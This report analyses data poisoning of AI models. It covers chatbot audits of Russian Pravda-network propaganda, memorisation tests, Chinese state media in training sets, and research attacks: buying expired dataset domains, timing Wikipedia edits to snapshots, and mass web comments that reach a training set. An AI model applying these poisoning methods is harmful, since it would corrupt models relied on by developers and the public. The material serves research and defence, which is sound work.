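The most explicit statement of intent comes from John Mark Dougan, a former deputy sheriff from Florida who now makes propaganda in Moscow. He told a conference there in January 2025 that "we can actually change worldwide AI" by publishing Russian narratives. The Pravda sites have spread some of his stories, but NewsGuard offers no evidence that he runs the sites.

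Dougan has also boasted of having "infected approximately 35 per cent of all worldwide artificial intelligence", according to a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). NewsGuard reported in 2024 that chatbots repeated Dougan's stories 32% of the time. He may have rounded up NewsGuard's figure, in which case his claim isn't independent evidence. His remarks do show that at least one Russian propagandist wants to influence AI models.

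### Two audits with very different results

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots for its March 2025 report. It chose 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread and asked the chatbots about each one in three ways. With "innocent" prompts, it asked neutrally whether the claim was true. With "leading" prompts, it treated the claim as true and asked for details. With "malign" prompts, it tried to get the chatbots to produce misinformation, sometimes by including instructions for getting around their safeguards. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of the answers, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no real answer in 18.22%.

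Alyukov and colleagues ran a similar test on 22 April 2025, about six weeks after NewsGuard's report, and published it that October in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review. Of their 13 prompts, five came from NewsGuard, three were about false claims that reputable media had widely debunked, and five were about details so obscure that nobody had publicly debunked them. They entered each prompt into four chatbots, four times in Manchester and four times in Bern.

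| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini, Grok, Claude, Meta AI, Perplexity, Le Chat, Pi, You.com | ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-2 |
| Prompts | 45 (15 claims, three styles) | 13 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counts as a failure | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat urging caution | Confirming the claim |
| Failures | 151 (33.6%) | 21 (5.0%) |
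| Answers with links to Pravda sites | 56 (12.4%) | 34 (8.2%) |

Much of the gap comes from how the questions were worded. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts either assumed that the false claim was true or were designed to make the chatbot misbehave. NewsGuard doesn't break down the results by prompt style, so the rate for neutral questions could be much lower than the overall 33%. Leading questions are still a fair test, since people who have heard a rumour often ask about it as though it were true. NewsGuard's example is "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" The app was never available in Ukraine, but six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact.

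The results also depend on how answers are scored. If a chatbot repeated a claim but advised caution, NewsGuard counted the answer as a failure, while Alyukov and colleagues did not. They accuse NewsGuard of lumping together false claims that chatbots repeated and claims that chatbots flagged as disinformation. That seems only partly fair, because NewsGuard's published rules count an answer as a debunk if it labels the claim as misinformation. The two sets of rules differ mainly on vaguer answers. Among answers that cited Pravda sites without supporting the claim, Alyukov and colleagues found that about a third treated the sites as one side of "conflicting reports". Such an answer would leave many readers thinking the claim might be true.

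The two audits agree much more closely on how often chatbots linked to Pravda sites, a measure that depends less on judgement. The comparison isn't exact, because two of the chatbots NewsGuard tested never cite sources and NewsGuard counted only links to false stories. Some companies may also have made changes in the six weeks after NewsGuard's report.

The lower figure, 5%, comes from 416 answers, but these are closer to 52 separate results, one for each combination of chatbot and prompt. For most of the chatbots, only 3% to 4% of repeated answers to the same prompt differed in whether they supported the claim. Gemini alone produced 14 of the 21 failures, so a different choice of four chatbots or 13 prompts could easily have changed the figure.

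### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to Pravda sites to data voids. When reliable outlets haven't covered a subject, a chatbot's live search is more likely to return pages from the Pravda network.

Each prompt produced 32 answers. The five obscure prompts led to 20 Pravda links in 160 answers (12.5%), the five NewsGuard prompts led to 14 in 160 (8.8%), and the three prompts about widely debunked claims led to none in 96. So Pravda sites did not appear among the sources when plenty of better pages were available, at least for this small set of claims.

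False stories tend to create data voids, because newspapers rarely report that something didn't happen. Even when a newspaper does refute a false story, a chatbot may find the propaganda and miss the article. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a report by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, notes that leading newspapers in democracies usually charge for access or block AI crawlers, while state media from countries such as Russia and China are free to read.

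Data voids and grooming could both be true explanations, though Alyukov and colleagues treat them as competing. They argue that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure stories, whereas this one reposts everything. However, reposting everything also fills many voids, including ones the operators never thought about. Data voids explain when chatbots cite the network, but not what the operators hoped to achieve.

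It also leaves open whether training contributed. Only four of the answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim, so at least 17 of the 21 failures must have had another basis. The chatbots could have found the claim on other websites, learned it in training or accepted what the prompt implied. Counting links can't distinguish between these, because a model that had learned a claim in training could repeat it without citing anything.

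Alyukov and colleagues think it unlikely that the models made up their false answers, partly because several chatbots failed on the same prompts. But Kim and colleagues found that models often share mistakes, and here the prompt gave every model the same false claim.

### How a search problem became a training claim

The links that chatbots gave in NewsGuard's audit suggest that the chatbots were using live search. One chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025 about Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Donald Trump. NewsGuard published its report two weeks later, on 6 March, so the chatbot can't have learned about the article in training.

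NewsGuard's report accordingly opens by accusing the network of infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots. But it later explains LLM grooming as saturating training data with disinformation, and it presents the audit as confirming the American Sunlight Project's warning, although NewsGuard hadn't looked at any training data. Other accounts dropped the distinction between retrieved data and training data. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reported that the articles had "made their way into the bots' training data". The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, an entry in a public record of incidents, also states as fact that the articles entered the training data.

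The audit is also hard to use as evidence of grooming because the Pravda sites only repost what others have published. A chatbot that repeats one of their stories could have got it from RT, Telegram or a newspaper that reported the rumour, and if the answer has no link, readers can't tell which.

### Audits from 2026

Later audits disagree just as widely, and the choice of questions again explains much of the disagreement. The highest figures come from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI). Its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026) deliberately asked about data voids, topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets barely covered. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a contested or false claim in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71%.

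Here, too, "repeated" covers a wide range of answers. Asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found reports only from Russian state media and no independent confirmation. GDI counts this as repeating the claim, although many people would call it a good answer. Among the answers that repeated a claim, 28% of Claude's and 48% of Mistral's presented it as true. That is about 20% of all Claude's answers and 34% of all Mistral's, which are better figures to compare with the 5% that Alyukov and colleagues found.

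GDI asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times. Some answers said there was no evidence that Russia had taken the village, and others stated as fact that it had.

The British think tank Demos tested how AI models handle claims from a different source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian organisation that the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that Demos collected 3,000 answers from five models in a study published in July. About one in six answers supported or amplified the organisation's claims, 31% used its narratives without mentioning where they came from, and 52% refuted them.

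The largest audit, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), found the least propaganda. Its system automatically generated 6,000 questions, some from Kremlin propaganda and some from ordinary news reports about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five leading models. Even when the questions were about narratives the Kremlin was promoting, fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with those narratives, and the rate was lower still for questions based on news reports. More than half of the answers that presented the Kremlin's view of events also cast doubt on it.

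Greene and Shapiro argue that earlier audits exaggerated the problem mainly because the auditors asked too few questions and chose them by methods that outsiders couldn't check. Their own figure is the best available guide to what an ordinary person asking about Ukraine will see, but GDI's results are more relevant to someone asking about a particular rumour that nobody has debunked. Which model did best depended on the measure. Google's Gemini never cited Kremlin domains, Anthropic's Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's view, and OpenAI's ChatGPT rarely agreed with it.

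Like earlier audits, these measured chatbots' answers. Researchers had to examine web crawls to find out whether the propaganda had reached training data.

### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

In April 2026, the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, reported in *Pravda in the pipeline* that Common Crawl had archived only 37 pages from the Pravda network's English-language site by November 2024. A year later it had about 40,000.

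The network makes its articles easy for crawlers to find. Each website can publish a file that tells crawlers which pages they may visit, and the Pravda site's file points them to a sitemap that leads quickly to its articles. DFRLab thinks the crawler also began to treat the site as more valuable in late 2024, which fits Nagel's statement that Common Crawl takes more pages from domains that are well connected by links. Some of the links may have come from reputable places. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) had found Pravda pages cited in Wikipedia articles and in the notes that X users attach to misleading posts. DFRLab didn't test whether these links affected the crawler.

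The figure of 37 is further evidence that the 2025 audits were measuring live search. If Common Crawl had almost none of the English site's pages in late 2024, the chatbots NewsGuard tested a few months later can hardly have learned much from those pages through Common Crawl. But AI companies also run their own crawlers, and DFRLab's count may not include the address where the network's English articles previously appeared.

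Although forty thousand pages are a tiny part of Common Crawl's archive, DFRLab says they will "almost certainly" skew future models' answers about subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. Anthropic and others did find in an experiment that as few as 250 malicious documents could compromise a model. But DFRLab looked at the unfiltered crawl, so its finding doesn't show how many of the pages a developer would keep. DFRLab, which counted only the English site, also suggests that the effect may be larger in other languages. That seems more plausible, because a model has less text in those languages to outweigh the propaganda.

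### What one model had memorised

DFRLab also tested whether Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, had learned any propaganda. It gave the model the opening of a known article and checked whether the model continued with the original words. A model that reproduces a long passage exactly was almost certainly trained on it.

The test couldn't settle the question about Pravda, because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. DFRLab therefore tested material from other operations:

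| Material | In Common Crawl | What Llama reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda's English site | 37 pages by November 2024, about 40,000 a year later | Too recent to test properly |
| An RT article from January 2023 on alleged US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Almost the whole article |
| A fake news site from Doppelgänger, a Russian influence operation | Nearly 10,000 pages | Nothing |
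| Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms | Pages without their article text | Nothing from those pages |
| Press releases that Glassbridge sites also carried | Readable text | One release almost word for word, and some firms' contact details |

Glassbridge failed because its pages load their articles with JavaScript, code that runs in the reader's browser. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run JavaScript, so it saved the pages without their articles. The press releases didn't depend on JavaScript, and Llama could complete one in which a Chinese state broadcaster promoted a documentary about the Iraq War. But that release had also gone out through PR Newswire, a commercial distribution service, so Llama may well have learned it from other websites.

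The contrast between RT and Doppelgänger is harder to interpret. DFRLab thinks Llama memorised the RT article because Common Crawl had archived it so often. But Meta removes duplicates before training, which could have reduced the 17 copies to one. The article may also have appeared on many other sites, perhaps in slightly different versions that survived deduplication.

DFRLab concludes from the Doppelgänger result that pages in Common Crawl don't necessarily end up in a model's training set. That is true, since Meta filters what it collects, but the test can't show that Meta removed these pages. Models usually memorise only passages that appear many times in their training data, and they can learn a claim without being able to reproduce the article it came from. Llama may have been trained on some of the Doppelgänger pages without memorising them.

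DFRLab's conclusion that training data "has already been compromised" is reasonable for RT's article. For the Pravda network, the audit shows only that a public crawl contains its pages, and no test has yet shown that a model learned from them.

### State media that models did learn from

The evidence is much better for Chinese state media. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) traced text through most of the steps for which evidence is still missing in Pravda's case.

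The researchers searched CulturaX, a filtered training set derived from Common Crawl, for long overlaps with two collections of Chinese news. One contained newspaper articles based on government scripts, and the other came from an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping. About 3.1 million of the Chinese-language documents (1.64%) matched, 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

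They then tested whether commercial models had memorised this material. They gave each model the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. Messing, who co-wrote the study, later repeated these 2023 and 2024 tests on newer models, which completed substantially more.

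To see whether such text changes a model's answers, the team trained Llama 2 13B, a small open model, further on Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted news articles, the model's answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects and ordinary Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect. The team calls this an imperfect substitute for training a model from scratch. The same articles could have a smaller effect if they were scattered among trillions of other words.

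Commercial models answer questions about China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English, as one would expect from this experiment. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their results could have another explanation, but argue that state media's influence best explains them all.

They also think this influence has so far been unintentional. China's government wrote the articles for people to read. Only 12% of the matching documents in CulturaX came from known government or news sites, so most of the text reached the training set through other websites that had copied it. The Pravda network's articles may be less likely to reach training data, because the network has few readers to copy them and developers can fairly easily exclude its domains, as the makers of TildeOpen did.

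A better test of the Pravda network is now possible in principle. It would need a base model whose training data runs well into 2025, and passages that appear only on Pravda sites. The network copies its articles, so a model could have learned ordinary passages from RT or TASS, but passages containing the network's own translation errors would be more useful. If a model with live search off completed a whole paragraph with the same mistakes as a Pravda page, it would very probably have learned the paragraph from the network.

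## Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots as ways into datasets

The operators of the Pravda network can't control which of their pages a crawler collects, so they publish as many as they can. An attacker has much less to guess with some datasets, because their makers either publish the exact addresses users will download the content from or copy a public website on dates anyone can look up.

Carlini and colleagues measured how much of ten image datasets and of Wikipedia an attacker could have changed by exploiting this. They released their study in 2023 and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. The study's figures are for 2022 and 2023. Since then, the makers of the largest dataset have withdrawn and replaced it, and Wikipedia has changed how it makes its snapshots.

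### Why a list of addresses depends on later owners

Christoph Schuhmann founded the non-profit LAION in 2021 to create open datasets, according to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026). LAION found its images through Common Crawl and used the descriptions that websites attach to their pictures as captions. LAION's *Questions, answered* explains that the organisation downloaded the pictures to compute how well they matched their captions, then discarded them. Later users must download the pictures again, so what they get depends on who controls each web address at that time. Split-view poisoning exploits this weakness.

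Suppose the hobbyist's page about Nosuch files included a photo of a measuring instrument, and the photo is on the list with the caption "Nosuch recorder". If the domain lapses, a stranger can buy it and serve a picture of a cat at the photo's address. The caption stays the same because it is stored in the list, so everyone who downloads the dataset after that gets a cat labelled "Nosuch recorder". The stranger can leave the cat there for as long as they keep the domain, so they don't need to know when people will download the dataset.

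Criminals exploited lapsed domains long before anyone trained models on web images. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier research on people who took over the domains of closed banks, or domains that hosted scripts other websites still loaded. Some also used a lapsed domain to take over its email addresses.

### How many images were on expired domains

The team looked up every domain in the ten datasets in May 2022 and again that August, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it.

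| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | Share on expired domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% |
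| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% |

The first three are collections of faces, and the last three together make up LAION-5B. Older datasets generally had a larger share of images on expired domains, but the newer ones are so much bigger that they had far more such images in total. LAION-400M had about 2.9 million, while PubFig had only about 4,000 despite its much higher share. The team later added three collections released in 2023, with shares between 0.09% and 0.24%.

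COYO-700M is the main exception to the pattern. The team checked it on 30 August 2022, the day it came out, and found that an attacker could already buy control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, so some of the first domains had time to expire before the list was released.

Speculators hold some expired domains and ask high prices for them, so the team left those out and priced the rest in July 2023. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000). According to the paper's table, $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the least exposed dataset and at least 0.61% of the most exposed. The paper's text gives a slightly higher range.

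### Whether such small shares matter

The 0.01% threshold comes from earlier experiments that manipulated models by altering about that much of their data. In those experiments, the attacker could change both the images and their captions. Someone who buys a domain can change only the images, so it wasn't obvious that the attack would still work.

Carlini and colleagues tested poisoning on a private copy of LAION-400M, which they altered and used to train a model that matches pictures with text. For each of 20 targets, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. Ten of the attacks were meant to make the model mistake a particular picture for an unrelated object, and six worked. The other ten were meant to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, classify a harmless picture as unsuitable, and nine worked.

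A model can therefore be poisoned even when the captions are left alone, and the share of poisoned data needed can be far below 0.01%. However, the evidence comes from one training run of one fairly small model, and the team knew exactly which pictures it wanted the model to misread. An attacker with a vaguer aim, such as making a model worse at recognising cars in general, might need much more poisoned data.

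### Who was still downloading the images

An attacker who buys a domain today can't affect people who have already downloaded the pictures. By 2022 some of these lists were many years old, and most researchers might have been sharing existing copies. The team therefore bought six expired domains from each dataset and began recording incoming requests in August 2022.

The domains received about 15 million requests a month, many from ordinary crawlers and people browsing. The team counted visitors as dataset users only if they requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on the six domains, including at least one from each. At least half of their requests to the team's domains also had to be for that dataset. For Conceptual Captions 3M, these conditions reduced the count from 2,401 visitors a month to 64.

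The order of the requests made it almost certain that these visitors were downloading the dataset. Each list is in random order, yet most visitors requested the images in that same order. About three-quarters of the traffic also carried the signature of img2dataset, the standard tool for downloading such datasets.

In all, the team counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. The paper gives the monitoring period as twelve months in one place and six in another, so the rate was about 70 or about 130 a month. The real number of people exposed was probably higher, because the count leaves out anyone who spread a download over several computers or took only part of a dataset. Many users of LAION's data took only part of it, such as LAION-Aesthetics, a selection of its more attractive images.

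Carlini writes in the talk abstract *Practical poisoning of machine learning models* that the purchases gave the team control over 0.01% of each dataset. If so, the only step left in the attack was to serve the false images.

Instead, the team's domains returned a standard "not found" error, which downloading tools skip, so users got the same dataset as if the domains had stayed unregistered. Each domain's home page explained the study and offered to return the domain to its former owner, but nobody asked. The team recorded visitors' network addresses only in scrambled form, and the institution's ethics board exempted the study from full review. Before publishing, the team warned the makers of all ten datasets.

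### Signs of earlier abuse

The team also checked whether anyone had already used the attack, by searching for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now served different pictures.

The comparison was fairly simple for Conceptual Captions 3M because they had the original pictures. Among domains that hosted more than ten images, one fitted the description. A speculator had bought it and answered every request for an image with an advertisement. A stricter comparison, which detected any change to a file, added two more domains, but in both cases the original owner had let the registration lapse, then renewed it and saved the pictures in a new format.

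LAION-400M was harder to check because nobody had kept its original images. The team instead compared numerical summaries of the originals with two later downloads. By August 2022, 183 million images had changed at least slightly, and 4.2 million of the dataset's 5.6 million domains hosted at least one changed image. The team checked a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious.

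This makes a large attack on either dataset before late 2022 unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence against a small one. The team's experiment needed only 1,000 pictures for each target, and an attacker could have spread that many over domains outside the sample. The search also covered only two of the ten datasets.

Some people have tried to spoil image data openly, without using expired domains. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes a protest on ArtStation, a site where artists show their work, after the release of Stable Diffusion. Users uploaded pictures containing the words "NoAI" to taint the training data of future image generators.

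### The reviewers' objection

The conference's reviewers accepted the paper with a serious reservation, which appears in the published version. They argued that the attack works only where standard protections such as content hashes are missing, so it doesn't reveal a flaw in any established security method.

Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked the protections, as did three more released after the paper first appeared. They compared the attack to common computer break-ins that still succeed because people don't take precautions programmers have known about for years.

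Both sides have a point, but the reply matters more to users of these datasets. The two oldest face collections, PubFig and FaceScrub, came with hashes, but nearly all the tools people used to download them ignored the hashes.

### The image datasets since 2023

Several dataset makers acted on the warning. Both Conceptual Captions datasets, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B now come with content hashes, and the team added an option to img2dataset that checks them. *DataComp* (2023) describes an even larger list of 12.8 billion images and includes a hash for each one as a "safeguard for data poisoning". But DataComp's makers still publish the images' addresses rather than the images themselves. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), an audit of that list, notes that DataComp's makers believe the list overlaps substantially with LAION-5B because both come from Common Crawl.

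The biggest change was unrelated to poisoning. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that LAION-5B contained links to images of child sexual abuse. LAION (2023) responded that its datasets contain only links, not images, and took LAION-5B offline for a safety review. In August 2024, LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. heise online's *RE-LAION-5B* reports that it covers 5.5 billion images, that LAION removed 2,236 links, and that each entry still consists of an address and a hash, not the image itself.

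So the study's most important dataset still depends on whoever owns each web address, although a careful user can now detect replaced content. In June 2026, LAION was offering the English part of the new version to anyone who agreed to share their contact details.

It is unclear how many people still train on these lists. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) names LAION-5B, COYO-700M and Conceptual Captions among the prominent datasets for image generators. But *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* says it is hard to tell how much current image generators rely on LAION, because developers have become cautious about disclosing their training data. A company that downloaded the pictures in 2022 and kept them is safe from anyone who buys a domain now.

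Nobody appears to have repeated the 2022 count of expired domains, so the current shares and prices are unknown. More of the original domains have presumably lapsed, since LAION-400M is now five years old, but other people will have bought many of them, given the brisk trade in lapsed domains that SC Media reported. A repeat of the count would miss those domains because they are registered again. A count of the listed domains that have changed owners would be more useful, since each of those can now serve content that the dataset's makers never saw.

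Most text datasets are less exposed to split-view poisoning because developers usually work from stored copies of web pages, such as Common Crawl's, which a domain's new owner can't alter.

### Why an attacker can anticipate a Wikipedia copy

Stored copies have a different weakness. According to Carlini and colleagues, Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers to collect its live site, so people who want the text use complete copies published by Wikimedia, which runs the site.

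Wikipedia volunteers normally undo vandalism quickly, so a false edit made at a random time will probably be gone before the next snapshot. Frontrunning poisoning therefore depends on how accurately an attacker can predict when the snapshot will happen.

At the time of the study, Wikimedia started a copy of the English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. The job took nearly a day, but it went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, and Wikimedia published its progress. Using only public records, the team could predict when the job would reach a given article, with an average error of about an hour.

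### Where the 6.5% estimate comes from

A planted edit ends up in the copy only if two things happen. The attacker has to make the edit before the job reaches the article, and nobody must undo it before then. The team estimated the share of edits that would meet both conditions by averaging over all articles:

share = average of (in time) × (1 − chance of reversion before the copy)

The first term is 1 if the edit comes before the copy and 0 if it comes too late. The team could only estimate a range of times in which Wikimedia might have copied each article. They counted an edit as in time only if it came before the earliest of these times, and required it to survive until the latest. This method counts some edits that would have succeeded as failures. By this count, 6.5% of edits would have succeeded.

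To estimate how quickly editors undo changes, the team used the record of every edit from January 2021 to June 2022. They identified reversions by typical words in editors' comments and assumed that each one undid the edit just before it. The attack could work only because some reversions were slow. About half came within five minutes, but 32% took more than an hour and about 10% took more than a day.

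The estimate assumes that editors would undo a malicious edit as quickly as the average edit they revert, which includes honest changes that somebody disagreed with. Obvious vandalism would probably disappear sooner, and a plausible false date in an obscure article might last much longer. The method also underestimates how long a bad edit survived if other edits came between it and the reversion.

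The calculation also assumes that Wikipedia doesn't block the attacker, and the team admits that blocks and edit limits would probably keep anyone from reaching 6.5% of all articles. The team picked the most favourable timing in hindsight, which raises the figure somewhat, but it allowed only one attempt per article. The 6.5% is best read as a cautious estimate of the chance that a single edit ends up in the snapshot, not as the share of Wikipedia that one attacker could realistically change.

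The team based its estimate entirely on published records. Test edits would have given better data but harmed Wikipedia and its volunteers, so the team made none.

The team repeated the calculation for 35 other language editions and found that 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between copies, so it is easier to predict when an article will be copied. These estimates are rougher than the English one because nobody on the team was an active editor of any edition, and they had to work out which words usually mark a reversion in each language.

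### How Wikipedia's copies changed in 2026

Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. Carlini and colleagues had suggested copying articles in random order, or withholding each copy until editors had time to correct it. The changes that followed were made for other reasons.

In January 2026, Wikimedia decided to stop making the second copy each month and to publish the output of a new export system alongside that of the old one (Wikimedia, 2026). A staff member confirms in Wikimedia's *SQL metadata files problem* that the job now runs only on the 1st, instead of on the 1st and the 20th. An attacker therefore has one opportunity a month instead of two, but can look up the date as easily as before.

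The new system may matter more. Wikimedia's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* (2025) describes the source of the new exports, an internal table that holds the current text of every page and is updated once a day. The 6.5% estimate doesn't carry over, because the old system read the articles one after another. The new figure could be higher or lower, and nobody appears to have published one. Wikimedia's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025) makes clear that its goal was reliability.

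The old system also remains in use. Wikimedia now describes some of its files as outdated, but said in the January discussion that it had no plans to remove the file with only the current articles and a few related pages. That file is a natural choice for a training set because it leaves out old versions and most discussion pages.

Some developers may not use the monthly files. Wikimedia also offers regularly updated copies through its commercial service, Wikimedia Enterprise. The large AI companies' exposure depends on which of these sources they use, and that is mostly unknown.

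### How much of a training set is Wikipedia

Wikipedia used to make up a large part of language models' training data. Carlini and colleagues note that it supplied more than 75% of the words in the training set of BERT, an influential 2018 model. It made up 1.5% of the Pile, a later and much larger dataset.

Wikipedia's share is even smaller in recent collections. Graf and colleagues report that Wikipedia accounts for 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection behind Olmo 3, while Common Crawl accounts for 97%. Even if an attacker had changed 6.5% of those Wikipedia articles, the altered articles would have made up only about 0.004% of all documents, less than half of the 0.01% that earlier experiments used as a reference point.

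This comparison may make Wikipedia look less important than it is. Developers can train on trusted sources several times, so Wikipedia's influence can exceed its share of documents. Carlini and colleagues also point out that training sets for other languages tend to rely on Wikipedia more heavily than English ones do, and many of the non-English editions had the higher estimates.

The number of malicious documents may also matter more than their percentage of the dataset. UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* reports that the experiment in which 250 malicious documents compromised a model covered four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that a model adjusts in training). Graf and colleagues note that the number needed didn't depend on the size of the model or its training set. Dolma 3 has roughly ten billion documents, so Wikipedia's 0.067%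 is nearly seven million articles, and 250 would be a tiny fraction of them. But the experiment planted backdoors, in which a particular phrase sets off unwanted behaviour. The same number may not be enough to teach a model a false statement, especially if thousands of other pages contradict it.

An edit that reaches a Wikipedia snapshot must also pass the developer's own filters. Graf and colleagues criticise earlier work on poisoning for ignoring this step, which the 6.5% estimate also omits. A false sentence in an otherwise normal article would probably pass filters like Olmo 3's.

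## How much planted text survives into a training set, and what it does there

Graf and colleagues followed planted text from an ordinary web page through the crawl and a developer's filters, then tested how such text affects a model. They studied comments because many websites let strangers post them. Spammers and propagandists already post comments in bulk, and posting them requires no special access to the websites or the AI company.

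The team took pages that Common Crawl had already collected, replaced existing comments with planted ones, and ran the altered copies through much of the software that prepared Olmo 3's training data. It posted nothing on real sites, but it did post test comments on private installations of WordPress, the most common blogging system, to check that a crawler would find them in the page's code.

### The chance that a comment gets through

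To estimate inclusion probability, Graf and colleagues multiply three chances:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

P(injectable) is the chance that a crawled page has a place where outsiders can add text. P(captured | injectable) is the chance that the comment on such a page remains in the readable text that software extracts. The last term is the chance that a page with a captured comment passes the developer's filters.

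The team scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. Text extraction, which removes menus and other clutter, kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Only about 5.5% of the remaining pages then passed filtering.

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

So if an attacker tried to comment on randomly chosen crawled pages, about 0.13% of the attempts would put a comment in the training set. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 0.15%, with no explanation for the difference.

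The 5.5% is the share of pages that passed three filters. Crude rules about length, symbols and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages. A filter for English kept 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of the pages left.

The filters evaluate whole pages, and the planted comments averaged only 37.5 words, so whether a comment gets through depends mostly on the page around it. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, and the team found no significant effect from replacing those comments with planted ones. Rewording the planted comments over several rounds to get them past the filters didn't significantly help either. None of the filters checks accuracy, and one test comment that passed claimed that gravity doesn't exist in Australia.

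The team also removed duplicate documents, which made no difference to survival. That makes sense, because two different pages aren't duplicates just because they contain the same comment. The Olmo team's last pass removes long passages that recur across the collection and could catch some repeated comments, but the estimate doesn't appear to include that pass.

### How far to trust the 0.13%

The 3.4% figure is probably too high for a real attacker, because it counts every page that has comments, and an attacker can't necessarily post on all of them. In a separate count in the paper's appendix, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment systems let people post without creating an account. The team also acknowledges that websites may block automated posting in ways that a saved copy of the page doesn't show. The simulation also leaves out moderators, who might delete a comment before the crawler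 arrives.

The figure could be too low for some developers, however. Those who train on many languages would keep pages that the English filter removed. Developers may also repeat the pages with the best quality scores, as the Olmo team did, so a model could train on one surviving comment several times. All the filtering figures come from one open pipeline, and companies that keep their methods secret may get quite different results.

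Graf and colleagues' comparison of the 0.13% with Wikipedia's smaller share of Dolma 3, 0.067%, makes the attack look stronger than it is. An attacker would have to try every page in the crawl to reach 0.13%, and the comparison is between a share of unfiltered pages and a share of a processed collection.

To get 250 planted comments into a training set, the team estimates that an attacker would have to try commenting on 100,000 to 1 million pages, allowing for an inclusion probability somewhat lower than 0.13%. The team thinks automated commenting could do this. It took the target of 250 from the backdoor experiment in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), but the documents there were much longer than comments and had a different purpose.

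### Why advertisements fail as a route

Anyone can also put their words on other people's websites by buying advertisements. But Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in the more than a million advertising slots they examined in Common Crawl's pages, and 92.9% of the slots were empty containers. Advertising networks usually use JavaScript to choose what to show when a page opens in a reader's browser, so Common Crawl misses the advertisements just as it missed the Glassbridge articles.

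A crawler that runs JavaScript wouldn't help the attacker much. The team reloaded 10,000 pages in a browser, and most of the slots filled. But 75.9% of them held a frame that loads the advertisement from another company's server, and browsers keep the contents of such a frame separate from the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained text that a crawler could collect, but none of it came from an advertiser. About two-thirds of it was links that Google displays when it has no advertisement to show, and the rest was stray code.

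These results apply only to advertisements that networks place automatically. The team left out sponsored articles, which the website's owner approves and which an attacker would find hard to place on a large scale.

### What rewriting removes

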